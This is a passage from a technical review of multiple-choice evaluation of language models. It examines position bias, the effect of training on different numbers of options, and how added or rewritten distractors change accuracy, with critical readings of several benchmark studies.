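Li and Gao traced much of this to a few vectors stored in late MLP layers. When a prompt activates one of these vectors, the vector raises the score of certain tokens. In GPT-2 Large, the tokens it raised most were "A" with and without a space, followed by others such as "An". In GPT-2 Medium, they were mostly "a", "an" and "another". The models' preference for option A may therefore come partly from the English article, which fits the idea that common tokens have an advantage. This link to word frequency is only suggestive, since Li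 and Gao didn't vary how often the models saw "a" in training. (Wiegreffe and colleagues make a similar guess about an early preference for A in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they didn't test it either.)

Changing the vectors in GPT-2 reduced the number of A answers, so the vectors are a cause of the bias. Li and Gao also report that average accuracy rose by over 70%, but their test almost guaranteed an improvement. They mainly used questions that the models had wrongly answered with A, so accuracy started at zero and suppressing A could only raise it. In their two-option set, every correct answer was at B, so a model that never chose A would score 100%. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't show that the edited models understand the questions better.

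### Causal attention and the order of the prompt

Almost all current language models use causal attention, so each token can receive information only from the tokens before it. In the original planet question, Mars comes first, so the model processes it without information about the other planets, but it can use the other three when it processes Saturn, which comes last. Reordering the options therefore changes the model's internal representations of them as well as their labels.

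Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, showed a related effect by changing where a passage appears in the prompt. They tested 21 open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, about the same as with no passage at all.

The models could repeat the options slightly better when the passage came last, so they hadn't simply forgotten them. Five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3 points, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain much either. The gap was only 2.3 points for the Flan-T5 models, which process the prompt without causal attention. Ok and Lee then changed how information could flow from the passage to the options.

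| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from receiving information from it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% |

These are interventions, so they provide causal evidence that the options need information from the passage. The blocked version probably exaggerates the effect, because it scored 12 points lower than the version with the passage last. Blocking attention inside a trained model may also disrupt it in other ways.

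Chain-of-thought reduced the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points, and from 11.8 to 2.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When a model writes out its reasoning, the new tokens come after both the passage and the options and can draw on both. The same mechanism may help explain why chain-of-thought often makes models less sensitive to option order, but this is an extrapolation, since Ok and Lee didn't reorder the options.

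Ok and Lee compared questions by the position of the correct answer. Moving the passage to the end lowered scores by 22.4 points when the correct answer was at A and by 9.9 points when it was at D. They attribute the difference to D being closer to the passage, but the same pattern would appear if models guessed D more often when they had no usable information from the passage.

Causal attention can explain why order matters, but probably not which position a model prefers. LLaMA-30B and GPT-3.5-turbo both process text from left to right, yet LLaMA-30B did best when the correct answers were at A, and GPT-3.5-turbo when they were at C. This difference must come from something else, and training is the obvious candidate.

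### Training on two options or ten

In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that training can create a letter preference. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the correct ones more likely. They randomly removed wrong options from about 8,000 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions to make versions with two, four, six and eight options, then trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on each version.

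Guo and colleagues gave the models ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly from A to J, and sampled eight responses to each. Both models chose A and B far too often after training on two-option questions, but chose almost evenly after training on ten-option ones. The models without this extra training fell in between, so some of their preference must have arisen earlier.

This comparison isolates the effect of the number of options, because the copies began as the same model and trained on the same questions. A likely explanation is that two-option training never rewards an answer from C to J. However, two-option questions are also easier to guess, and a model that has learned to guess might default to the first options it sees. Labelling each pair with two random letters from A to J would help separate these explanations and show whether the models had learned to prefer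 the letters A and B or the first two positions.

The number of options in training also affected accuracy. Llama scored 52.4% on the ten-option test after two-option training and 58.6% after ten-option training. On a two-option test, it scored 80.3% after two-option training and 77.0% after ten-option training. The preference for A and B may explain part of the lower score on the ten-option test, but Guo and colleagues didn't measure how much.

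### Where models put the correct answer in their own questions

A model's preference can also affect where it puts the correct answer when it writes questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write four-option questions about school subjects and news articles. On the school subjects, Llama models most often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models rarely put it at D. If developers train a new model on such questions without shuffling the options, it could learn that D is seldom right, although Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

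Removing the labels made the models more likely to put the correct answer first. The odds rose by 76% overall, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. The rate rose for nine of the ten models and stayed at about 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This effect is causal because the researchers removed the labels by changing the instructions. Since models put correct answers first even more often without labels, a preference for the letter A can't be the only reason they do so.

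Tang and colleagues then trained probes on the stems that the models had written. Before a model had written any options, the probes predicted better than chance where it would put the correct answer. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models may implicitly plan the position, but this result is correlational. For example, most models tended to put the correct answer at A in mathematics, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising a mathematics question.

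Researchers tested whether the internal state of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while it writes a question's stem affects where it puts the correct answer. They took 200 questions for which the model had put the correct answer at A. While the model was writing the stem, they added a vector to its internal state that should push the answer towards B. At the best setting, this moved the correct answer to B in 22% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% for random vectors of the same size.

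The intervention sometimes changed more than the position of the correct answer. A question about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent, with Asia correctly placed at B. In another case, the question and options stayed the same, but the model marked B as correct when the right answer was still at A.

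## Adding wrong options

Accuracy usually falls when an evaluator adds wrong options to a question. Guesses are less likely to be right, and additional plausible options make the question harder for a model with partial knowledge. The model may also have trouble comparing many options. On the planet question, a model that can tell Jupiter from any other single planet may still choose wrongly from a long list, for example by picking one of the first options. This mistake shows little about its knowledge of astronomy, but it matters when a model has to pick one of several hundred diagnoses or software tools.

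MMLU-Pro, the best-known test with added options, can't separate these causes. Models scored 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU, but as Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) point out in *Rigel-Ladon*, MMLU-Pro has harder questions as well as up to ten options instead of four. A better-controlled study keeps the questions fixed and changes only the number of options.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

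Adding wrong options can lower accuracy because blind guesses are less likely to be right. Chance-normalised accuracy, which is $(A-\frac{1}{N})/(1-\frac{1}{N})$ for accuracy $A$ with $N$ options, corrects for this. If it still falls as the evaluator adds options, worse odds for blind guesses don't fully explain the drop.

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from law exams at the University of Zurich. For 385 of its questions, they made versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, keeping the question and its legal statements the same.

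| Model | 4 options | 32 options | Normalised, 4 options | Normalised, 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.6% | 35.6% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 60.9% | 33.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 16.0% | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 26.3% | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 24.9% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 21.8% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 17.0% | 0.33 | 0.14 |

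If Gemini-2.5-Pro had lost only its lucky guesses, it would have scored about 59% with 32 options. It scored 35.6%, so lost guesses explain roughly 9 of the 33 points it lost. Fan and colleagues interpret these drops as a sign that models guess and rely on spurious signals, and warn that standard multiple-choice tests may give overly optimistic results.

The way the options were built suggests a less damning explanation. Each question has five statements, and each option is a combination of them, such as "the first and the fourth are correct". The longest version lists all 32 possible combinations, so a model has to judge every statement correctly to find the right one. With only four options, a model can often misjudge one statement and still answer correctly, because the wrong combination it arrives at is probably not on the list.

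Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81.3% of the time, independently of the others. It picks the listed combination that best matches its judgements, guessing among any that tie. Its expected accuracy is about 71% with 4 options, 56% with 8, 44% with 16 and 36% with 32. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 69%, 52%, 45% and 36%. The same calculation can be used to predict each model's fall in accuracy from its score with 32 options. Fan and colleagues measured a smaller fall than predicted for six of the seven models, and a larger one for DeepSeek-V3.

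Partial knowledge of the law is therefore enough to produce drops this large, even if a model has no trouble with long lists. The four-option score is a valid measure of performance on an easier task.

### How much harm more rivals should do

A fall in accuracy is surprisingly large only if it exceeds what added competition alone would cause. A lottery gives a simple estimate. Suppose the correct option holds 19 tickets and each wrong option holds one. The correct option wins 95% of the time (19 out of 20) against one wrong option and 68% of the time (19 out of 28) against nine. The odds, meaning the number of right answers per wrong answer, are inversely proportional to the number of wrong options.

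The rule assumes that every added option is as tempting as the earlier ones, and that adding an option doesn't change how the others compare. Khan and colleagues tested it on Laya, a small neural network that takes a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. Its tasks included sorting customer messages by topic and staff requests by department. They kept each question fixed and made each longer list by adding options to a shorter one.

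Laya's accuracy fell somewhat more slowly than the lottery rule predicts. The odds were proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(N-1)^{c}},$$

with $c$ between 0.68 and 0.88, where the lottery rule has $c = 1$. With $c = 0.8$, a model that scores 95% with two options would score about 77% with ten. A curve fitted to lists of up to six options predicted the accuracy for seven to twelve within 0.6 points on average. It didn't work everywhere, though. On a pool of 35 labels drawn from five different kinds of question, the predictions for the longer lists were off by 5 to 11 points.

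Khan and colleagues also had Laya compare the correct option with each rival one at a time. The strength of the strongest rival predicted well which questions Laya would get wrong with the full list, and combining the one-on-one results reproduced its accuracy on full lists to within 4.7 points. Most of its errors therefore came from rivals that already did well against the correct option in a pair. Laya isn't a chatbot, and another model wrote and labelled its test questions, so the value of $c$ may not apply to other systems. The lottery rule is still a useful baseline, because a much larger drop in accuracy than it predicts suggests that more than ordinary competition between options is involved.

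By this standard, a recent set of medical results looks unremarkable. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and a collection of difficult real cases from a medical journal. They began with the correct answer and one of the question's original wrong options, chosen at random, then restored the other original options one at a time. These are the results on MedQA when the models answered directly.

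| | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 76.6% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 57.4% |
| Average, normalised | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2, normalised | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The average fell by 19 points, which the CLEAR study interprets as growing difficulty in telling signal from noise. But the models would lose about 14 of those points just by guessing blindly whenever they didn't know the answer. With five options, GPT-5.2 did better than the 84% that the lottery rule predicts. The journal cases were harder for it. Its accuracy on them fell from 90.0% with two options to 78.5% with four (0.80 to 0.71 after normalisation), a slightly smaller fall than the rule predicts.

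Normalisation also weakens the study's finding that larger models lose less accuracy when distractors are added. Going from two options to three on MedQA lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 14 points and the 72-billion-parameter version's by 7. But the small model guesses more often, so it loses more correct answers when an extra option makes lucky guesses less likely. Between two and five options, both models' normalised scores fell by about 0.10, from 0.33 to 0.23 for the small model and from 0.76 to 0.66 for the large one. The large model still lost a smaller share of its score.

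Chain-of-thought didn't reduce the loss per added distractor either. With four options, it raised average accuracy by less than a point on MedQA and MedMCQA and lowered it by 2 points on the journal cases. GPT-5.2, one of the study's two commercial models, scored 10 to 13 points lower on each set when it reasoned first.

### City names in biology questions

An evaluator can test whether a longer list of options in itself lowers accuracy by adding options that are obviously wrong. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, added city names to the options for the biology questions in WMDP. One question asked which body cavity contains the pituitary gland, and its options included "Kyoto" and "Minsk" alongside "Cranial" and "Spinal". They shuffled all the options and averaged the results of three runs.

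With ten options instead of four, accuracy fell by between 9% and 13% of its original value, and with 26 options, by between 11% and 17%. Plausible wrong options could explain the results on law and medicine but not these drops, because a person who knows some biology would ignore an option such as "Kyoto".

Lost guesses can't explain these drops either. A model would score 85% with four options, which was typical of the stronger models at the time, if it could answer 80% of the questions and guessed at the rest. If it guessed blindly among all ten options, including the cities, its accuracy would fall to 82%, a relative loss of under 4%. If it ignored the cities, as it should, it would lose nothing. The usual normalisation would be misleading here because it would subtract a chance level of 10%, while a model that guesses only among the original four options still has a one in four chance.

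The remaining explanation is the format. A longer list may make it harder to compare the real candidates or to link the chosen one to its number. The models may also be unused to long lists. Guo and colleagues trained models on questions with two to ten options and found that accuracy fell further as the difference between the number of options in training and in the test grew. The fall was steeper when the models had trained on fewer options than the test contained. City names are also strange answers to a biology question. Adding six of them caused most of the loss that Ivanov and Volkov measured with 22, so the oddity of the added options may matter more than their number.

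On WMDP, where a low score is the reassuring result, such a loss makes a model seem safer than it is.

Ivanov and Volkov propose adding options as an easy way to make benchmarks useful again when leading models score too high to tell apart. They also made a harder version of MMLU by giving every question ten options and asking two questions at once. Larger models scored within about 5 points of their MMLU-Pro results on this version, although building MMLU-Pro took experts and much harder questions. The new version is useful for spreading out scores, but it also shows how little we can learn from a score about why a test is hard. For example, a model could fail MMLU-Pro because it can't do the physics, but fail the new version because it loses track of two lists of options at once.

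Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 to be more resistant, but they didn't test any.

### Cases where more options made little difference

Other studies found that adding options barely affects some models' accuracy. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave five models MMLU-Pro questions with one to nine of the original wrong options. With more options, accuracy fell only slightly for most models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fell more for GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest. They conclude that extra options no longer easily mislead current models.

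The slight decline is striking because accuracy should fall even if extra options only make guesses less likely to succeed. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses at the rest should fall from 85% with two options to 73% with ten. Lost guesses alone could explain that 12-point drop, so a slight decline leaves little room for any further harm. However, Ling and colleagues don't correct for chance, and they show the accuracies only in a chart.

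The kind of question seems to matter too. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found this in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* when they compared lists of 5 and 11 options for 300 primary-school maths problems and 300 small logic puzzles. The last option was always "Something else". For the maths problems, each wrong option was a number 5% away from the right answer, a number 20% away, or the result of a senseless calculation with numbers from the question. The shorter list had one of each kind, and the longer list had three.

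On the maths problems, GPT-4o and two small Llama models did about equally well with both lists. A model that works out the answer before looking for it in the list should perform this way, because the number of wrong options doesn't affect the calculation. On the logic puzzles, all five models generally did better with the shorter list, and GPT-4o scored between 3 and 8 points lower with the longer one.

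GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemma 7B also had trouble with the longer list on maths problems, and it seems to have affected their choice of option more than their reasoning. People checked every step of the models' written solutions. When "Something else" was never the correct answer, GPT-3.5 chose the right option for 83.7% of the problems with 5 options and 71.7% with 11, but the share of problems with fully correct reasoning fell only from 80.7% to 79.0%. For Gemma, the share of correct choices fell by 22 percentage points and the share with fully correct reasoning by 5.

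Most of this loss therefore happened after the calculation, when the model had to pick its result from the list. Lucky guesses could account for only about 2 of GPT-3.5's 12 points, because its reasoning was wrong on few problems and it had little need to guess. Song and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024, and current models are much better at arithmetic and at following a format.

### A spelling test with one hundred options

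Lists of ten or eleven options may be too short to challenge a strong model. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, therefore built a test in which a model must find the one misspelled Korean sentence among up to 100. The wrong options are sentences with no mistakes.

They placed each of 30 sentences with a spelling or spacing error in lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. For every sentence and list length, they ran 1,000 trials, each with newly drawn wrong options in a new random order. To make sure the labels were right, they kept a sentence as an error only if three Korean spell checkers all flagged it, and as correct only if none did.

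The easy version drew its wrong options from short, simple sentences, and the hard version drew them from sentences of every level of complexity. Lee and Son tested two Google models and three models from Korean companies.

| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Hard, 4 options | Hard, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
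| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

(An appendix gives 82.7% instead of 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro on the hard list.)

Blind guessing explains almost none of these falls, because the models already scored so high with four options. Lee and Son measure the rest of the fall with a "Bubble Index", which is 1 minus the ratio of normalised accuracy with 100 options to normalised accuracy with 4. On the hard lists, the index is 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.82 for EXAONE. They interpret a high value as inflated competence that disappears when the list gets longer.

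The index is a less specific measure than its name suggests, because it also includes the effect of ordinary competition. EXAONE's collapse on the hard lists is the most dramatic result in the table, but the lottery rule predicts it closely. With three wrong options, EXAONE failed to pick the misspelled sentence in about a fifth of the lists, which is about 4.3 right answers for every wrong one. With 99 wrong options there is 33 times as much competition, so the rule predicts an accuracy of 12%. EXAONE scored 14%.

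EXAONE's fall on the easy lists is better evidence that it has trouble with length. A short list has three wrong options, and a long list has 99, or 33 groups of three. EXAONE chose a wrong option in 0.17% of the short lists, so if length did no harm in itself, it should choose one in at most 33 times as many of the long lists, or 5.6%. It chose one in 28.6%. No other model exceeded this 33-fold limit by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

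On the hard lists with 100 options, HyperCLOVA X chose one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the correct answer was among them. The excess was 31 points for EXAONE and 2 or 3 for the Gemini models. HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE, the two models with the largest falls, thus seem to choose an early option when they can't find the error, which is a form of the position bias already known from questions with four options. A.X-4.0 slightly favoured options towards the end of the list.

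A longer list also makes a longer prompt, and models might have trouble with long texts. Lee and Son tested this by adding irrelevant padding before or after the task: an article about astronomy in Korean or English, rows of symbols, or a list of meaningless items. The padding made even a four-option prompt roughly as long as an ordinary prompt with 100 options. The results stayed largely the same for most models, so length in tokens doesn't seem to be the main problem. The exception was HyperCLOVA X, whose score on the easy lists with 100 options fell by 48 points with the English article in the worse of the two positions.

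Each figure in the table comes from 30,000 trials, but the test contains only 30 different mistakes, and some are much harder to spot than others. A 95% interval that accounts for this puts Gemini 3 Pro's normalised accuracy on the long hard lists between 0.77 and 0.94. That is still far above EXAONE's, but an interval this wide makes small differences between models unreliable. Finding a spelling error is also an unusual task, because a model can check each sentence on its own. Lee and Son leave open whether questions about facts or reasoning would give similar results.

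### Choosing among hundreds of candidates

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, covers more kinds of task and examines the errors more closely. It used lists of 5 to 160 options for tasks that included finding the passage that helps answer a question (HotpotQA), choosing a diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC), classifying scientific papers and answering MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy fell on all of them as the number of options grew.

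On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% with 5 options to 28.7% with 160. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95.3% to 62.2%, while Qwen3-30B fell only from 99.3% to 91.2%. The researchers extended the diagnosis task to 640 options and added GPT-5.4, which scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. The three open models scored 9% or below with 640.

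These falls are again smaller than the lottery rule predicts. Starting from GPT-5.4's 98.5% accuracy with four wrong options, the rule predicts 62% with 160 options and 29% with 640. The accuracy curves alone therefore don't prove that models compare long lists badly, and that claim depends on the study's other experiments.

#### Text length and confidence

Lin and colleagues partly ruled out text length as the main cause of the decline. They kept the number of options fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of neutral filler. On HotpotQA, this lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by less than half a point on average and raised Phi-4-mini's by 6 points. On the diagnosis task, the three open models lost between 2.5 and 6.5 points on average. Adding options lowered the two smaller models' accuracy far more than filler did. However, a HotpotQA prompt with 160 options has about 14,400 tokens, so the filler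 covers only about half of the relevant range. Making the wrong diagnoses wordier also did not reproduce the steady decline.

Lin and colleagues then measured the models' confidence in each option by the probability that they would write its number as the answer. As the list grew, the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong one shrank, and for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini it became negative on HotpotQA. The correct option's score fell sharply, while the wrong options' scores stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the lead shrinks because models lose confidence in the correct answer, not because they gain confidence in the wrong ones.

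Ordinary competition could produce the same pattern. The probabilities add up to 1, so the correct option's share shrinks when added options receive some of the probability. The strongest wrong option's share shrinks for the same reason, but this is offset because the strongest of 159 wrong options is likely to be stronger than the strongest of four. Showing a separate loss of confidence would require comparing the correct option with the same rival as the list grows. Khan and colleagues did this with Laya and found the opposite effect, with each doubling of the list multiplying the odds of the correct option against a given rival by between 1.3 and 7.9. Whether the same holds for large language models is an open question.

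#### The pull of the first options

The evidence on position is stronger. With 160 possible diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The models still preferred early options when Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering so that the first option had the highest number, which shows that the preference depends on position rather than label.

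Another experiment shows that this preference lowers accuracy. The researchers moved only the correct option, so differences between the wrong options can't explain the results. Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct option less often the later it appeared, and the effect grew with the length of the list. The researchers also identified the wrong option that the model favoured before they inserted the correct one. The model usually switched to the correct answer if it was near the front, but often didn't if it was near the end.

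It is less clear why models favor early options. The measurements don't support the explanation that models attend more to those options. With 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini attended more to the later options, yet both chose early ones too often.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B also answered after writing out their reasoning, criticising their own first answers, receiving worked examples or comparing options two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but it still fell substantially as the lists of options grew.

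#### Staged comparison

Staged comparison, a kind of knockout tournament, worked better. The evaluator divides the list into small groups, has the model choose one option from each, and repeats the process with the chosen options until one remains. With 160 options in groups of up to five, the model makes 32 choices in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1, or 42 in total.

Lin and colleagues report that staged comparison raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options, on both HotpotQA and the diagnosis task. The gain was smaller in their more detailed figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose 13.5 points, from 57.5% with a single long list to 71.0% with staged comparison. Staged comparison took 42 calls to the model per question instead of one, but only about two and a half times as long, because many of the calls can run at once.

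Comparing a tournament of small groups with a single long list gives the best evidence that long lists themselves cause errors. A model with a fixed ranking of the 160 candidates would pick the same one both ways, because its top-ranked candidate would win every round. On at least 13.5% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B could find the correct answer in small groups but missed it in the long list, so missing knowledge does not explain those errors.

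In staged comparison, a model that rejects the correct answer in the first round can't choose it later. The risk of eliminating the correct answer grows with the number of rounds, which may be why groups of 10 or 20 worked better than smaller ones. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew, whatever the group size.

Lin and colleagues also showed the model the whole list in several random orders and had it choose among the winners. They report 76.5% for this method, which would make it better than staged comparison and require fewer model calls. But when they repeated it five times with different random orders, on the same task with the same model and list length, it averaged 54.4%. That is slightly below the score for a single long list, and the runs differed by only about a point. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the result for staged comparison is safer to rely on.

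## Rewriting the wrong options

An evaluator can leave the odds of a lucky guess unchanged by keeping the stem, the key and the number of options, and changing only what the distractors say. Suppose a model gives every option a score $s$ and picks the highest. It answers correctly when

$$s_{\text{key}} > \max_j s_{d_j},$$

where $d_j$ is the $j$th distractor. A correct answer therefore shows only that the key beat the strongest distractor on offer. The model may have recognised the key or just found it the least bad.

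Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tested small open models on 1,000 MMLU questions after replacing every wrong option with the name of an unrelated city. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. The models could now answer correctly by picking the only option related to the subject, even without the knowledge the question was meant to test.

Harder distractors lower accuracy for the same reason, but the interpretation of a drop depends on which wrong options the model chose. Choosing Neptune on the planet question suggests a gap in knowledge, while choosing gibberish suggests that the model isn't really reading the options.

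### Scrambled and extracted distractors

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the wrong options with gibberish. They tested BERT, a Google model from 2018, after training it further on questions about short passages. In one version of the test, each wrong option was a sentence from the passage with its words shuffled, such as "'s work . is very He after a tired often day". In another, the wrong options were shuffled copies of the correct answer.

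| Question set | Chance | Original distractors | Shuffled passage sentences | Shuffled correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | 25.0% | 75.6% | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| RACE-High | 25.0% | 64.7% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| MC500 | 25.0% | 69.3% | 36.7% | 63.6% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 62.8% | 30.6% | 41.2% |
| MCScript | 50.0% | 87.7% | 14.5% | 55.6% |
| MCScript2.0 | 50.0% | 83.9% | 15.4% | 52.1% |

On MCScript, which has two options per question, BERT chose the shuffled sentence over the correct answer about 85% of the time. Guessing would have led it to do so only 50% of the time, so something about the shuffled sentence made BERT favor it. Si and colleagues argue that BERT mainly matched keywords, and so tended to choose an option that shared many words with the passage.

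Their further conclusion that BERT can't detect word order goes too far. On MC500, BERT picked the correct answer over shuffled copies of it 63.6% of the time, where chance is 25%. Matching keywords couldn't have helped, because the copies contain the same words. A one-word answer can't be shuffled, so this version of the test may also contain some questions with identical options. BERT's training also did little to teach it to reject gibberish, because the options it was trained on were readable.

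Si and colleagues report no human test. They relied on the shuffling to keep the distractors wrong, and reshuffled any text that stayed too close to its original order.

A year later, *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used readable distractors. Its benchmark, AdvRACE, replaces the distractors of 4,934 RACE questions in two ways. The first uses a model trained to find answers in a text to extract likely-looking phrases from the passage. These phrases should be wrong, because RACE's correct answers don't normally appear in the passage word for word. A program then keeps three phrases that share few words with the correct answer or each other. The second uses another model to write new distractors from the passage and question.

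The extracted phrases lowered accuracy more than the written distractors did. The accuracy of ALBERT, the best of the four models tested, fell from 86.0% to 52.0% with the extracted phrases and to 70.9% with the written distractors. BERT's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 32.9% and 56.3%, respectively. This is again consistent with keyword matching, since the extracted phrases repeat words from the passage.

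Si and colleagues had professional annotators answer 50 questions from each set and let them mark a question as unanswerable, for example because it had several correct options. The annotators accepted 98% of the questions in both rewritten sets and answered about 95% of those correctly. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out that one in ten questions is flawed, but even that many flawed questions couldn't explain ALBERT's 34-point fall.

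One of the paper's examples is debatable, though. A character named Everett wants a town councillor to fund a skateboard park, and one extracted distractor begins with "repair the fence", which Everett also proposes in the passage.

### Magnet options

Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, looked for wrong options that attract a model whatever the question. They collected 8,372 options from RACE and had models score each one on 346 questions about other passages. An option's interference score is the share of these questions on which it beats all four original options:

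$$T_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[s_i(o_k) > \max_j s_i(o_{i,j})\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $s_i(o_k)$ is the score of the irrelevant option $k$ on question $i$, and the $o_{i,j}$ are that question's own options. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. With an ideal model, every irrelevant option would score 0, but some scored around 0.8. Lin and colleagues call these magnet options. The strongest were combinations such as "all the above". An option stating that the passage doesn't reveal how a film's story ends reached about 0.34.

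In the main test, a magnet replaced one of the three original distractors, so each question still had four options. The magnet "A, B and C" cut the accuracy of six models from 61–85% to 6–30%. ALBERT-large fell from 75.2% to 6.4%, and RoBERTa-large, the best model, from 84.6% to 29.7%. The film statement had a weaker effect, lowering RoBERTa-large's accuracy by only 5 points, although it halved the accuracy of the smaller ALBERT model.

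These models scored each option with the passage and question but without the other options, so they couldn't check whether A, B and C were all true. They had probably learned from their training questions that options combining the others are often correct. The result is strong evidence of a bias in these models, but it doesn't show that a current chat model, which reads the whole list, would make the same mistake.

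Scoring each option separately helps in this kind of test because a new distractor can't change the key's score. Every newly lost point therefore means that the new distractor outscored the key. When a chat model's prompt contains all the options, each one can affect how the model processes the others, so a rewritten distractor might also weaken the key.

The magnets didn't mislead people. Twenty volunteers correctly answered 94% of the questions with magnets and 90% of the unchanged ones. Further training helped the models resist magnets. Lin and colleagues added a fifth option, drawn from 400 strong magnets, to every training question. RoBERTa-base then scored 72.5% on questions with "A, B and C", up from 16.6%. With the film statement it scored 77.8%, higher than its 72.3% on the original questions, because the magnet had replaced a real distractor and the model could now reject it easily.

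### Distractors from a medical knowledge graph

More recently, researchers have tried to write distractors that would tempt an expert. Yang and colleagues mainly used the six medical question sets from their shuffling results, discussed earlier, to test rewritten distractors. They started from a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases, symptoms, drugs and other medical items. Their program finds the question's terms in the graph and follows links to related items. It favours items close in meaning to the question and its answer, but avoids those that stand for the answer itself. DeepSeek V3 then uses these paths of linked items to write the distractors.

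The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original distractors to the new ones.

| Model | MedBullets | MedQA | Lancet | MedMCQA | MedXpert | NEJM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | −10.6 | −15.0 | −16.4 | −10.7 | +8.4 | −16.2 | −10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.7 | −15.3 | −16.4 | −11.3 | +3.0 | −17.2 | −11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −12.3 | −14.3 | −17.6 | −7.7 | +6.6 | −16.8 | −10.4 |
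| Qwen2.5-72B | −12.3 | −15.0 | −16.9 | −11.0 | +5.6 | −20.1 | −11.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −12.2 | −14.7 | −15.1 | −13.1 | +8.8 | −16.2 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −11.6 | −14.2 | −16.3 | −11.3 | +6.8 | −15.7 | −10.4 |

Accuracy rose on MedXpert, the hardest set. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models may not understand such complex material well enough to make it harder. A reduction in the number of options could also explain the rise. The researchers say they kept the number the same, but their printed prompt specifies exactly three distractors, and MedXpert's text questions normally have ten options. If the new versions had only four options, the chance level rose from 10% to 25%, and DeepSeek V3's chance-normalised accuracy fell from 0.13 to 0.07.

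On average, the graph's distractors lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points more than those DeepSeek V3 wrote without it. On MedQA, however, the distractors written without the graph were harder for five of the six models.

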